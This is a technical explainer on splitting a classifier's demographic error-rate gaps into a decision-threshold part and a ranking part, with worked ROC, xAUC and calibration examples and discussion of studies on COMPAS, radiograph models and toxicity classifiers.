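# Whether a classifier's group disparities come from its decision threshold or its learned features

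## What a group gap is, and the two explanations for it

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as chest radiographs with or without a collapsed lung, or loan applicants who will or will not repay. Fairness evaluations measure how well such a model works for different demographic groups, such as women and men, old and young people, or people of different races, and the results often differ. A group gap is the difference between these groups in a stated measure, for example the share of sick patients the model detects.

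Suppose a hospital finds that its model misses more cases in one group of patients than in another. It could change the score at which the model raises an alarm, which is a single number, or rebuild the model, which requires new training and probably new data. The right choice depends on where the gap comes from, which can't be determined from the gap's size. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the model ranks one group's images less well, that group needs a better model. If the error rates differ only at a cut-off that all groups share, the hospital can address the difference by adjusting the cut-off.

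Measuring a gap does not settle whether a model is fair. Neher and Wolfson (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that whether a performance difference in a medical risk model is unfair also depends on how the model is used, whom it affects and how large the difference is.

### From a case to a decision

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how a deep neural network processes a radiograph. Through a long series of transformations, the network turns the raw image into a list of numbers called the learned features. The main network in the study produces 1,024 of them. The last layer, called the prediction layer, weights the features and combines them into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The classifier calls the case positive if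 the score is at or above the decision threshold. A shared threshold is one that applies to everyone.

A gap can arise at any step along this path. The images of one group may be of poorer quality, or the features may fail to capture how the disease looks in that group. The prediction layer may put the wrong weights on good features. Or the model may distinguish sick from healthy equally well in both groups, but the threshold may fall at a different place in each group's range of scores. The final error rate combines the effects of all of these.

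### The definitions, on one table

The table below shows two invented groups of 1,000 cases each. The model assigns only four different scores in each group, and group B's scores are 0.2 lower than group A's. The counts in each row apply to both groups.

| Score in group A | Score in group B | Positives | Negatives | Share of positives in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
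| 0.7 | 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| All scores | All scores | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The base rate is the share of real positives in a group, here 50% in both. Medical papers call it prevalence.

With a shared threshold of 0.7, the classifier calls the top two rows in group A positive. These rows contain 250 of the 500 positives and 50 of the 500 negatives. The true positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity), which is the share of real positives that the classifier calls positive, is therefore 50%. The false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of real negatives that it calls positive, is 10%. In group B, only the top row reaches 0.7, so the TPR is 36% and the FPR is 4%. A pair of TPR and FPR is called an operating point. The shared threshold gives the two groups different operating points, and the group gap in TPR is 14 percentage points.

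The TPR is calculated only from cases whose true label is positive, and the FPR only from cases whose true label is negative. The share of all cases that the classifier calls positive depends on these two rates and also on the base rate, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out.

Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale moves each group through a series of operating points. Plotting these points with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every positive outscores every negative and 0.5 when the score is no better than chance. In the table, the AUROC is 0.75 in both groups. Many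 papers call it the AUC or c-statistic.

Calibration depends on the scores' values, not their order. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the agreement between predicted and observed values. Calibration within groups requires this agreement in every group, so 70% of each group's cases with a score of 0.7 should turn out positive. Group A meets this requirement, but in group B, 90% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, and every other score is also 20 percentage points too low.

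### One explanation: the scores of one group are offset

The classifier in the table separates positives from negatives as well in group B as in group A. Lowering the threshold for group B to 0.5 gives it a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%, the same as in group A. Every other operating point of group A can also be matched in group B by using a threshold 0.2 lower. The two ROC curves are therefore identical, and the whole gap in error rates at a shared threshold comes from the 0.2 offset in scores.

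Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call two groups' ROC curves "matching" when they pass through the same points, and "identical" only when the same threshold also leads to the same point in both groups. Most later papers that report identical or similar ROC curves mean only that the curves look alike when plotted, so there can still be a large gap between the groups at a shared threshold. The offset between the groups' scores need not be constant, either. An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores within a group, so stretching or squeezing one group's scores also leaves its curve unchanged.

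With an offset, the size of the gap depends on the shared threshold. In the table, the TPR gap is 20 points at a threshold of 0.5, 14 points at 0.7 and 36 points at 0.9. Above 0.9 it is zero, because the model labels nobody positive. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that an extreme threshold can shrink a gap by giving everyone the same label. A small gap at a single threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two groups alike.

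With an offset, group B has more missed cases than group A but fewer false alarms, so the model is not simply worse for one group. Glocker and colleagues found shifts of this kind in radiograph models and concluded that, for most of these shifts, the models performed differently across groups, neither worse nor better. That may not reassure patients, since a missed disease and a needless follow-up scan are not equally bad.

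Comparing scores across groups can reveal an offset that comparisons within each group cannot. In the table, a random positive from group A outscores a random negative from group B 92% of the time, compared with 52% when the groups are swapped. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found a similar pattern in real data. They trained a model on the records behind COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and gave higher scores to people less likely to reoffend violently. The within-group AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). Yet a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, whereas a white defendant who did not reoffend outscored a Black violent reoffender 81% of the time.

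An offset can be a calibration error, as it is in the table, but it can also arise from a score that has no calibration error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a score with equal separation and perfect calibration in two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second.

### The other explanation: one group is less well separated

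Now suppose group B has the same four scores as group A, but 50 of its positives move from the top row to the bottom one. At a threshold of 0.7, group B has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10%, against 50% and 10% in group A. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises group B's TPR to 60%, but it also raises its FPR to 30%, and at that FPR group A has a TPR of 70%. No threshold brings group B to group A's operating point. Group B's AUROC has dropped to 0.69 because the model now gives more of its positives the low scores typical of negatives, and moving the threshold doesn't change those scores.

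Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of both explanations in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, which studied models that detect abusive comments online. They called the offset a "score shift" and the weaker separation "low subgroup separability", and proposed using several measures together because one problem can mask the other in a single number.

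Both explanations can apply to the same gap. Hardt and colleagues analysed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting people who did not default as positives. At the customary cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white borrowers who would have repaid. The ROC curves also differed, with the scores predicting repayment most accurately for the white majority. A lender could equalise the TPRs in this population by moving the cut-off, but the score would still be less informative about minority borrowers. In chest radiograph models, by contrast, Lotfinia and colleagues found that race gaps within a hospital appeared mainly at the shared threshold.

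### A difference in ranking is not yet a fault in the features

When the groups' ROC curves differ, attributing the difference to the learned features requires separate evidence.

The AUROC depends on the patients as well as on the model. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* traces differences in the c-statistic between populations to the correctness of the model's coefficients and to the case mix, meaning how varied the patients are. If one group's patients tend to come to hospital early, when the disease is still faint, their AUROC will be lower even if the model performs equally well on any given image regardless of group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model may not perform equally for two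 groups on every measure. This held under every set of assumptions they considered about how the groups' data differ.

When the model is at fault, the problem may be in its prediction layer rather than its features. The features could contain everything needed to rank a small group's cases, while the layer's weights suit the large group that supplied most of the training data. Incorrect labels in one group would also lower its measured AUROC, even if nothing were wrong with the model.

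Matching ROC curves also do not rule out the features as the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with the same joint distribution of outcome, group and score. In one, the score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with group membership. In the other, the score is a single feature, such as income, that predicts the outcome directly and differs between the groups. Both produce the same pure offset. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but no test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores can tell them apart. Comparing ROC curves is such a test, so it can show whether a gap lies in the threshold or the ranking, but not what caused it.

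### "Threshold" has two meanings

Papers on fairness also use "threshold" for a limit on the gap itself. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) uses the word both ways. Its model flags a patient at a score of 0.2285, which is a decision threshold. Its fairness analysis allows groups to differ by up to 0.05 in AUROC and 0.10 in the false negative rate, the share of real positives that the model misses. The largest gaps were 0.030 and 0.034, so the model passed and its developers made no correction.

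This report uses "tolerance" to mean the largest group gap that someone has declared acceptable before seeing the results. Many authors call this a pre-registered fairness threshold, which can be confused with the decision threshold. The difference matters because moving the decision threshold may fix a gap, while moving the tolerance after seeing the results only changes whether the gap counts as acceptable.

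### The order of work

An analyst should write down the tolerance before starting, although they will use it only at the end. The steps that take little work come early. Lotfinia and colleagues likewise suggest that developers examine each group's decision threshold before retraining a model.

1. Split the gap. Compare the groups at matched operating points on their ROC curves. The part of the gap that disappears is the threshold part, and the part that remains is the ranking part. This takes only the scores, the labels and the group of each case.
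2. Check calibration within groups, and compare the base rates. If the scores are offset, this helps to show why.
3. Move the threshold and record both the TPR and the FPR in each group, since a gain in one usually costs something in the other.
4. If a ranking part remains, test the learned features. This requires access to the inside of the model, and the test has to distinguish poor features from a poor prediction layer.
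5. Check who is in each group. Age, severity of disease, hospital and quality of labels can all differ between groups, and any of them can change the reading of the earlier steps.
6. Measure the uncertainty. Another sample of test cases would have given a somewhat different gap, and so would another training run of the same model.
7. Compare the gap, together with its uncertainty, with the tolerance. An estimate below the tolerance is not enough if the data are also compatible with a gap above it.

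## Splitting the gap with each group's ROC curve

The procedure for splitting a group gap has four steps.

1. Draw one ROC curve per group, using only that group's cases.
2. On each curve, mark the operating point that the shared threshold produces.
3. Move one group along its own curve until its FPR equals the other group's. This amounts to giving that group a different threshold on paper.
4. Read off the difference in TPR that remains. This is the ranking part, and the rest of the gap is the threshold part.

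A small group may have no threshold that gives exactly the FPR the analyst wants. With 40 negatives, for example, its FPR can only be a multiple of 2.5%. Analysts usually join neighbouring points on the curve with a straight line to fill in the values between them.

In the previous section's two invented examples, the offset produced only a threshold part and the weaker separation produced only a ranking part.

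### A gap with both parts

Now suppose that the scores of each group's positives and negatives are normally distributed with variance 1. Group A's negatives have mean 0 and its positives have mean 2. Group B's negatives have mean -0.5 and its positives have mean 1. Both of group B's means are lower than group A's, and they are also closer together, 1.5 apart instead of 2. These scores aren't probabilities, but ROC curves don't require them to be. The shared threshold is 1.

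| Operating point | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at the shared threshold | 1.0 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| Group B at the shared threshold | 1.0 | 0.067 | 0.500 |
| Group B moved to group A's FPR | 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.691 |
| Group A moved to group B's FPR | 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.691 |

The TPR gap at the shared threshold is 0.841 − 0.500 = 0.341. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 raises its FPR to match group A's and its TPR to 0.691. The ranking part of the gap is 0.841 − 0.691 = 0.150, and the threshold part is 0.691 − 0.500 = 0.191.

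In general, let A(f) and B(f) be the TPRs that the two curves reach at an FPR of f, and let a and b be the FPRs of groups A and B at the shared threshold. Then:

TPR gap = A(a) − B(b) = [A(a) − B(a)] + [B(a) − B(b)]

The first bracket, the ranking part, is the vertical distance between the curves at group A's FPR. The second, the threshold part, is the rise along group B's curve from group B's FPR to group A's.

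### Why the order matters

The analyst could equally have moved group A to group B's FPR, by raising its threshold to 1.5. The same gap then splits differently:

TPR gap = [A(b) − B(b)] + [A(a) − A(b)]

The ranking part is now 0.691 − 0.500 = 0.191, and the threshold part is 0.841 − 0.691 = 0.150. The threshold accounts for 56% of the gap with group A's FPR as the reference and 44% with group B's. Whether most of the gap comes from the threshold therefore depends on the choice of reference, which papers seldom mention.

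The order matters because the vertical distance between the curves changes with the FPR. It is 0.191 at an FPR of 0.067, 0.150 at 0.159 and only 0.044 at 0.5. The threshold part changes too, because one order measures it along group B's curve and the other along group A's, and the curves are not equally steep. The two parts swap values exactly in this example because group B's negatives lie 0.5 lower than group A's and its positives and negatives are also 0.5 closer together, so both moves end at a TPR of 0.691. With other numbers, the two orders would give unrelated pairs of values.

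One option is to average the two orders, which gives 0.171 for each part. This is a Shapley split, named after a game theory rule that credits each contributor to a joint result with its average effect over all the orders in which it could be added. The averaged parts still sum to the gap, and neither group serves as the reference. But no threshold produces a gap of 0.171. A hospital that wants to know what group B would gain at group A's false-alarm rate needs 0.191, not the average. It is safest to report both orders and the average, and to choose the order that matters most before looking at the results.

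The ranking and threshold parts can also have opposite signs. Adding 1 to all of group B's scores gives its negatives the distribution N(0.5,1) and its positives N(2,1). At the shared threshold, its TPR is then 0.841, the same as group A's, so the TPR gap is zero and an audit that checked only TPR would pass the model. But group B's FPR is 0.309. When the groups are compared at group A's FPR, the ranking part is still 0.150, and a threshold part of −0.150 cancels it.

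The same procedure works for the FPR gap, with the groups matched on TPR. In the original example, group B has a lower FPR than group A at the shared threshold (0.067 against 0.159). Group B would need a threshold of 0 to reach group A's TPR, and its FPR would then be 0.309, almost twice group A's.

The two operating points are sometimes enough to attribute the gap without the full curves. If one group has a lower TPR and an equal or higher FPR, its curve must run below the other group's at both FPRs, and the ranking part is at least as large as the whole gap in either order. If both rates are lower, as in the worked example, the curves are needed. A shift in base rates alone doesn't change the split, because, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves, each group's curve stays the same if its positives and negatives keep their own score distributions.

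### What the AUROC leaves out

Many evaluations compare only the groups' AUROCs. In the worked example these are 0.921 and 0.856. The difference, 0.066, is the average vertical distance between the curves over all FPRs from 0 to 1, including FPRs at which nobody would run the model. At an FPR of 0.04, which a screening programme might choose, the distance is 0.197, three times the average. Conversely, if the curves separate only at FPRs above 0.5, the AUROCs may differ even though the groups fare equally well at every threshold anyone would use.

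Comparing AUROCs is less reliable when the ROC curves cross, because the differences on either side of the crossing cancel. Take a group C whose negatives follow N(0,1), like group A's, but whose positives are more spread out, with a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2. Its AUROC is also 0.921, but its TPR is 0.776 against group A's 0.639 at an FPR of 5%, and 0.927 against 0.960 at an FPR of 40%. The curves cross at an FPR of about 20%, so the model ranks group C better below that point and group A better above it.

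Groups with similar AUROCs can have quite different TPRs and FPRs at a shared threshold. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on records from 2013 from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. One model predicted whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of an operation, and flagged patients with a predicted risk of 8.8% or more. Its TPR was 13.8 percentage points lower for women than for men, and its FPR was 11.4 points lower. Its AUROC was only 0.019 lower for women (95% interval from 0.063 lower to 0.017 higher).

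Both rates are lower for women and the AUROCs are close, so an offset is the natural explanation, but the interval doesn't prove it. An AUROC difference of 0.063 is close to the one in the worked example, where the ranking part was 15 to 19 points. These data therefore can't exclude a ranking part as large as the entire TPR gap. Checking this would require drawing the two ROC curves around the operating points and putting an interval on the distance between them.

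### Comparing scores across groups

In the previous section, comparing positives from one group with negatives from the other revealed an offset. Kallus and Zhou's xAUC (cross-group AUC) is the probability that such a positive scores higher than such a negative. It is also the area under a mixed curve, which plots one group's TPR against the other group's FPR as a shared threshold moves.

For normally distributed scores, we can compute the xAUC by subtracting the mean of the second group's negatives from the mean of the first group's positives, dividing by the square root of the sum of the two variances, and looking up the result in the cumulative standard normal distribution. In the worked example, a positive from group A outscores a negative from group B with probability 0.961, while a positive from group B outscores a negative from group A with probability only 0.760.

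A single xAUC depends on both the offset and the separation, while the difference between the two xAUCs is more specific to the offset. If all the variances are equal, this difference is zero exactly when the midpoint between positives and negatives is the same in both groups. Here the midpoints are 1 and 0.25, and the difference is 0.201. If the variances are unequal, the difference can be nonzero even when the midpoints are the same, so an analyst should also plot the score distributions.

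Kallus and Zhou found such differences where the AUROCs did not reveal them. On data from the Framingham heart study, a model of ten-year coronary disease risk had an AUROC of 0.768 both for women and for everyone else. The xAUC was 0.795 when comparing positives who were not women with negatives who were, and 0.737 for the reverse. The standard errors were 0.013 and 0.020, so the difference is suggestive but not large compared with its uncertainty. The difference was clearer on census data, with income above $50,000 as the positive outcome. A high-earning white person outscored a lower-earning Black person 94% of the time, compared with 87% when the races were swapped, although the within-group AUROC was higher for Black people (0.923) than for white people (0.898).

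They also showed that the AUROC of the whole population is a weighted average of the within-group AUROCs and the xAUCs. The weights depend on each group's share of the positives and negatives. If groups A and B each make up half of the positives and half of the negatives, the pooled AUROC in the worked example is 0.875, which differs from both groups' own AUROCs.

Borkan and colleagues developed closely related measures for models that score the toxicity of online comments. Their groups consist of comments that mention an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, and they compare each such subgroup with all the remaining comments, called the background. They compute three AUCs:

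- The subgroup AUC uses positives and negatives from the subgroup. It is the ordinary within-group AUROC.
- The BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments from the subgroup. A low value warns of false alarms in the subgroup.
- The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments from the subgroup with harmless ones from the background. A low value warns of missed cases in the subgroup.

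With only two groups, the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are the two xAUCs. If group B in the worked example is the subgroup, its BNSP AUC is 0.760, which is consistent with its many missed cases.

Two further measures, the average equality gaps, compare subgroup and background cases with the same label, one for positives and one for negatives. Each is the chance that a subgroup case scores higher than a background case, minus one half. They range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher. Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of difference to see which measures changed.

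| Simulated change in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Average equality gap, positives / negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small upward shift | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Large upward shift | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Large downward shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 / −0.50 |
| Weaker separation | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 / 0.48 |
| Wider spread, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 / 0.02 |

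A shift in a group's scores moves its positives and negatives in the same direction, so the average equality gaps have the same sign. Weaker separation lowers the scores of positives and raises those of negatives, so the gaps have opposite signs. None of the five measures changes with the wider spread in the last row.

Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective, a public toxicity model, on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates. The first version separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. Its BPSN AUC for the word was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The developers then added training examples to break the link between such words and toxicity, and the BPSN AUC was 0.91 in the sixth version. The average equality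 gap for harmless sentences fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word still usually scored higher than harmless sentences without it, but they now seldom outscored toxic ones.

### What thresholding adds to a disparity in the scores

The split so far concerns error rates and takes the scores as given. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) instead ask how much the yes-or-no decision adds to any existing difference between the groups' predicted probabilities.

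Their example is a company that hires 49% of female and 51% of male applicants. A model given only an applicant's gender correctly predicts hiring probabilities of 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects every woman and accepts every man, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. They define the margin complement of a case as the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Thresholding added the difference between the two groups' averages, which is 98 percentage points.

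For any score and threshold, the difference in the share of each group that the model calls positive equals the difference in mean scores plus the difference in mean margin complements. Thresholding can also shrink a disparity. In the first invented table of the previous section, the mean scores are 0.5 and 0.3, but at a threshold of 0.7 the model calls 30% of group A and 20% of group B positive, so the margin complement contributes −10 points. The threshold part of the TPR gap, however, is +14 points. The two quantities are easy to confuse but not interchangeable, because the margin complement concerns everyone's chance of a positive decision, while the threshold part of the TPR gap concerns only the real positives and compares them at a matched FPR.

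Plecko and Bareinboim then divide both terms by causal path. A direct effect runs straight from group membership to the decision. An indirect effect runs through something that group membership influences, such as education. A spurious effect reflects factors associated with the group but not caused by it, such as age. Under their causal assumptions, the best possible probability score has the same disparity along each path as the real outcome. Such a score therefore reproduces existing disparities, and any disparity in the margin complement is new.

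They applied this to intensive-care patients in Boston, with a model that selects the half of patients at highest risk of death or a long stay. Along the direct path, both the outcome and the thresholding made Black patients less likely than white patients to be selected for the most acute care. Along the other two paths, both made Black patients more likely to be selected. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, they detected a direct effect of race on the score but not on the outcome. Thresholding at 50% contributed to the disparity along all three paths.

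American discrimination law lets an employer defend some disparities as a business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of this defence. Under "weak" necessity, a score may reproduce a disparity that exists in the outcome, but the threshold must not add to it. Under "strong" necessity, the threshold's contribution is unrestricted. Regulators could otherwise overlook the choice between the two. Unlike the split by ROC curves, the causal part requires a diagram of which factors influence which, and it assumes that no important common cause is missing from the diagram.

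### Comparing two versions of a model

After developers retrain, compress or recalibrate a model, they check whether the group gap has changed. The gap can change simply because the new version calls more or fewer cases positive. Suppose a new version of the model in the worked example lowers every score by 0.5, which leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. At the same threshold of 1, the TPRs fall to 0.691 and 0.309, and the gap grows from 34 to 38 points. If the new version raises every score by 1 instead, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The model then looks much fairer, but its FPRs have risen to 0.500 and 0.309.

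An evaluator can separate this effect from the rest by running both versions on the same cases and setting the new version's shared threshold so that its overall FPR equals the old version's. Any remaining change in the gap comes from a change in the offset between the groups or in the ranking within them. Splitting each version's gap into its two parts shows which of these changed.

Pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by setting most of its weights to zero, provides a real example. Earlier studies had warned that it increases bias. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to recognise 40 attributes, such as glasses or a moustache, in photographs of celebrities. The average AUROC was 80.5% for the full network, 81.5% with 95% of the weights removed and 79.7% with 99.5% removed. But as pruning increased, the networks predicted the rarer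 value of each attribute less often, falling from 90% of its true frequency in the full network to 81% in the most heavily pruned one.

They measured bias by how far a network exaggerated the link between an attribute and a group, for example by predicting an attribute common among men for even more men. They reset the threshold once for each attribute, using the same threshold for every group, so that the network predicted the attribute at its true frequency. This reduced the bias at every level of pruning and almost removed it in networks with up to 90% of their weights pruned. The AUROCs are averages over everyone and are weak evidence about ranking within each group, so the effect of the reset is better evidence that much of the bias came from the threshold. The bias that remained in the most heavily pruned networks needs another explanation.

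The same problem affects comparisons of bias-reduction methods. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares one method that tunes its thresholds with others that keep the default threshold. The tuned method appeared to do the most harm to the worst-affected subgroup, with a median loss of 12.3 points of accuracy. The median loss was 6.0 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of negatives called negative. Balanced accuracy is less sensitive to the operating point than plain accuracy, but it still depends on it. In the worked example, raising group A's threshold from 1 to 1.5 lowers balanced accuracy from 0.841 to 0.812 with no change in the ranking.

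Recalibration usually keeps the order of the scores, which leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged. Davis and colleagues followed their surgical models for ten years, with and without updates that recalibrated the scores for all patients together. Without the updates, the gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity grew. Recalibration returned the gaps to about their starting size in the readmission model, slowed their growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. Where an update kept the order of the scores, it can only have changed the gaps by moving each group's operating point along the same ROC curve.

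An update can also make a model's scores bunch together, which neither part of the split describes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares versions of language models that grade research proposals. It distinguishes this loss of resolution from a moved origin, where all scores shift but keep their order, and a changed order, which no recalibration can undo. Moved origins and changed orders correspond to the threshold and ranking parts of the split, although the study did not involve demographic groups. After an update of the Mistral model, 93% of proposals received the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. An ROC curve built from such scores has only a few points that a threshold can reach, joined by long straight lines. Counting the distinct scores before splitting a gap is a quick way to detect this problem.

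Finally, a comparison of versions should consider more than the size of the gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) points out that a gap can narrow because the better-served group got worse. In its census example on employment, regular updates reduced the gap in FPR between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points on average, but the FPR for Black people was 0.56 points higher than it would have been without the updates. When Ceross and Zhu weighted the records to represent the population, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead.

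They also found that subtracting one absolute gap from another gives a biased estimate of the change. Chance differences between groups can be positive or negative, but taking absolute values makes them all positive, which inflates small gaps more than large ones. In one of their examples, the true gap is zero under the old model and 5 points under the new one. With 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured increase averages only 3 points, and averaging over more reporting periods doesn't correct it. Reporting each group's rates under both models, and keeping the sign of each gap, avoids the inflation and shows which group gained or lost.

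## What calibration and base rates contribute

Two groups can have different operating points at a shared threshold because the scores are miscalibrated, meaning that the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups. They can also differ when the same score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but one group contains more people at high risk. An analyst can correct miscalibration by changing the scores, but if the scores are already accurate, changing them to close the gap makes them less accurate.

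When a model's calibration differs between groups, applying one threshold to everyone works like setting a different threshold for each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from diabetes screening, where doctors might offer a blood test to everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a risk model that leaves out race underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. At an estimated risk of 1.5%, the real risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. The offset in the first section's table works the same way.

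### A calibrated score with unequal error rates

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and a classifier gives each person a score of either 0.2 or 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. In both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 are positive, and so are 20% of those who score 0.2. Half of group A scores 0.8, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: positives / negatives | 400 / 100 | 160 / 40 |
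| Score 0.2: positives / negatives | 100 / 400 | 160 / 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The score is perfectly calibrated within both groups, yet the TPR gap is 30 points. In Group B, 800 people have a score of 0.2. A fifth of them, 160 people, are positive. They make up half of all the positives in the group, and the classifier misses all of them.

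The AUROCs also differ, so a lower AUROC in one group is not enough to show a fault in the score. When the disparity is split into a threshold part and a ranking part, the sign of the ranking part depends on which group is moved. It is 22.5 points when group B is moved to group A's FPR and −26.5 points when group A is moved to group B's, because the ROC curves cross. The two parts still add up to the disparity, but the split can't show that the disparity comes from a difference in the groups' risks.

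Perfect calibration also doesn't prove that the score makes good use of the available information. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it rates everyone by postcode and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in postcodes with many defaults. In the two-score example, better features might likewise separate the 160 missed positives in group B from the 640 negatives with the same score.

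### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people called positive who really are positive. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links it to the base rate p and the two error measures:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the example, the PPV is 0.8 in both groups. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.06 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their TPRs and FPRs can't both match unless the classifier makes no false positives or finds no true positives.

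Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that its PPVs were similar for both races. Both claims were correct. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Equalising the FPRs while keeping the PPVs equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPVs differ may sometimes be better, for example by giving each group its own cut-off.

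Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Negatives have the same average score in both groups.

Three common fairness conditions for a risk score are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It can meet them approximately only if the data are close to one of these two cases.

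Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. Call the average score of the negatives F, and the average shortfall of the positives' scores from 1 M. At any calibrated score s, a share 1 − s of the people are negative and have a score of s, while a share s are positive and fall short by 1 − s. Both contribute s(1 − s) to their totals, so the totals are equal:

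(1 − p) × F = p × M

For each base rate, this is a straight line through the origin. Two lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where F and M are both zero and prediction is perfect. In the example, F and M are both 0.32 in group A, but in group B, F is 0.24 and M is 0.50.

Pleiss and colleagues also show that an analyst can equalise one of the two quantities, or one weighted sum of them, while keeping the scores calibrated. The best method is to pick people at random from the group with the lower value and replace their scores with that group's base rate. Raising M in group A to group B's 0.50 would require giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5, which would make the score useless for them.

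### An exact account of the trade-off

These theorems show that some difference must remain, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the amount for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within groups:

imbalance among positives + imbalance among negatives + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group A's share of the positives − group A's share of the negatives)

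Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores for people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of positive outcomes among people with the same score. Each term gets more weight where there are more people and where both groups are well represented.

In the two-score example, the mean squared error is 0.16. Group A has 61.0% of the positives and 42.4% of the negatives, so the right-hand side is 0.0298. On the left-hand side, the positives contribute 0.0176, the negatives contribute 0.0122, and miscalibration contributes nothing.

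Giving all 2,000 people the overall base rate of 0.41 as their score removes the imbalance but raises the total to 0.045, because the score becomes less accurate. All of that total is miscalibration, since 50% of group A and 32% of group B turn out positive at the same score. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they applied published bias-reduction methods to the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of difference tended to increase another and raise the total.

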